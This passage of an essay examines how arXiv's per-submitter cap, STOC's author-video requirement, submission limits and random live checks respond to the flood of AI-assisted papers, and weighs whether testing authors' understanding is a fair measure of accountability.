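Boboris (2026) explained arXiv's reasons for the cap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Before AI, people could write papers only so fast, and moderators dealt individually with the few who submitted far more than others. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for its staff and volunteer moderators. Boboris called the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. In a statement that Gault (2026) quotes, Dietterich blamed a fairly small share of authors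 who submit many low-quality papers and so delay other people's by days or weeks.

The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different members submit. Rejected papers count toward the cap, but corrected versions don't because arXiv limits replacements separately, so the cap doesn't discourage authors from correcting known errors.

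arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported. That is 4.4% more than in September, but October is a day longer. The daily average rose only from about 1,345 to 1,360, or roughly 1%. One month is too little to show whether the cap slowed the growth, and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it.

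Avasthi (2026), an advocate of preprints, objects that the volunteers' time now determines how much science enters the record each month. Researchers who work fastest with AI will reach the limit first, even if they chose the questions and judged the results themselves. Avasthi also notes that the cap applies to everyone, although arXiv blames only a few submitters, and that a paper mill can rotate its submitters as easily as a collaboration can. But a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work has to hold one back.

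These are fair criticisms of how arXiv designed the cap, but the claim about the pace of science is too strong. The cap limits papers, not results, and researchers can post elsewhere. It also allows 24 new papers a year, plus any that co-authors submit, and few people could answer detailed questions about that many.

Avasthi would rather have arXiv check provenance by machine. Papers whose claims link to data, code and a record of what AI did would go through quickly, and the rest would wait for a closer look. This could catch invented results, but it would do less about the thin papers arXiv complains of, because an agent that ran a trivial study would leave a genuine record of it.

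### STOC's test of understanding

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is testing whether authors understand their papers. The reason, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, is that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them, so an author might not be able to explain the result or answer basic questions after a talk.

The rules for the 2027 conference require authors to be human, give their names and take full responsibility for the contents of their submissions. Each person may submit at most five. The organisers post every submission publicly, partly to discourage unfinished drafts and partly so that reviewers can use AI tools without breaching confidentiality. The call for papers had told authors to post on arXiv first, but arXiv's cap would have made that awkward for anyone with five papers.

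Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the main results and the ideas behind the proofs. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to prepare slides with AI, but an author must give the talk. If no video arrives by the deadline, STOC treats the paper as withdrawn. The videos stay private. Reviewers don't have to watch them, but may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

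Submissions rose despite the limit. The two previous conferences had each received about 800, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time, but STOC lists 1,665. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, or about six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members. That is a lot of extra work, but far less than checking the proofs in every submission.

Some theorists want universities to test understanding as well. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes a proposal from a group of theory faculty that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, plus any number of earlier ones. Committees would also test candidates' understanding of those works more thoroughly, for example by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard. Fortnow doubts that other evidence will be reliable, because authors will word AI disclosures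 carefully once their careers depend on them, and AI already seems to write many recommendation letters.

Huiberts reports in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that many European employers and funders already judge people on a few papers, often three. A fourth paper then does little for a candidate's career, so candidates have less reason to sign work they haven't checked.

### Whether understanding is a fair measure

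Being able to explain a paper is only one part of accountability. Yip could probably have given a good talk on the findings about fertility in Hong Kong, but it would not have exposed the false references.

An author can also do badly on the test and still be right. Levent Alpöge could hardly have explained all of the Riemann hypothesis proof on video, yet formal checks confirmed it. This matters less for STOC, whose speakers need to be able to teach their results to an audience. A journal that exists mainly to publish correct theorems might reasonably accept the formal check and ask for an explanation later.

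The video itself has problems. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), Fortnow supports the video but notes that it shows only that at least one author understands the paper. Fortnow also worries that it will disadvantage non-native English speakers, and hopes reviewers will concentrate on the paper. The instructions make that worry more serious, since a poor talk alone can be grounds for rejection. An author who has learned a script may also sound convincing for 25 minutes but be unable to answer the first unexpected question.

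A short live call, like the one an editor could use to check an author they doubt, would be fairer and harder to rehearse for. The reviewer could ask where the proof uses a particular assumption and rephrase a question for someone struggling with the language. Each author could answer for their own part, which matters when a hydrologist and a statistician know different things about the same paper.

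Even with these faults, testing authors' understanding has an advantage over penalties because it happens before publication. An author who will have to explain a paper has a reason to read it first. The test also shows whether contacting them about an error would be useful, though it can't show that they would behave well when someone finds one.

### When one person signs too many papers

A human name on a paper means little if that person signs more papers than they can check. The *2027 Author Guidelines* for CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, allow each author to submit up to 25 papers. Spending one working day on each would take five weeks. *What Counts as Impact?* (Turner, 2026) quotes a *PLOS Biology* essay by Ran Blekhman, which argues that the scientific paper "has come loose from the science" because anyone can now generate a plausible one without doing research.

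Limits on submissions help only if they count all the papers a person co-authors. STOC's limit does, because it applies to every author, but Fortnow notes that it may hurt students whose adviser is on many papers. arXiv's cap protects moderators' time but doesn't stop a professor from being a co-author on 20 papers that other people submit.

Penalties also give people a reason to check what they sign, as long as someone is likely to notice the errors. Suppose a researcher posts unread AI-generated papers, and each has the same chance *q* of containing a slip that gets the researcher banned. The chance of a ban after *n* papers is:

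1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *q* is 5%, the risk is about 10% over two papers and about 71% over a full year's allowance of 24, so signing everything unread would be unwise. If *q* is 0.5%, the risk over 24 papers is about 11%, and many people might accept it.

*q* is probably falling because AI systems invent fewer references than they did a year ago, which makes an unread paper less likely to contain the kind of evidence that arXiv requires. The remaining errors, such as an unsuitable rule for removing data, can look like honest mistakes. A penalty for obvious carelessness therefore becomes weaker as the systems improve, even if the people signing the papers check no more than before.

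Random checks would not have this weakness. If a conference picked 5% of its papers at random and asked their authors to explain them in a live call, a person who signed 24 unread papers would have a 71% chance of being questioned about at least one, however polished the papers were. STOC would need about 83 calls, fewer than one per committee member. arXiv would need around 2,100 a month, more than its volunteers could manage, so universities and journals would have to make most of the calls.
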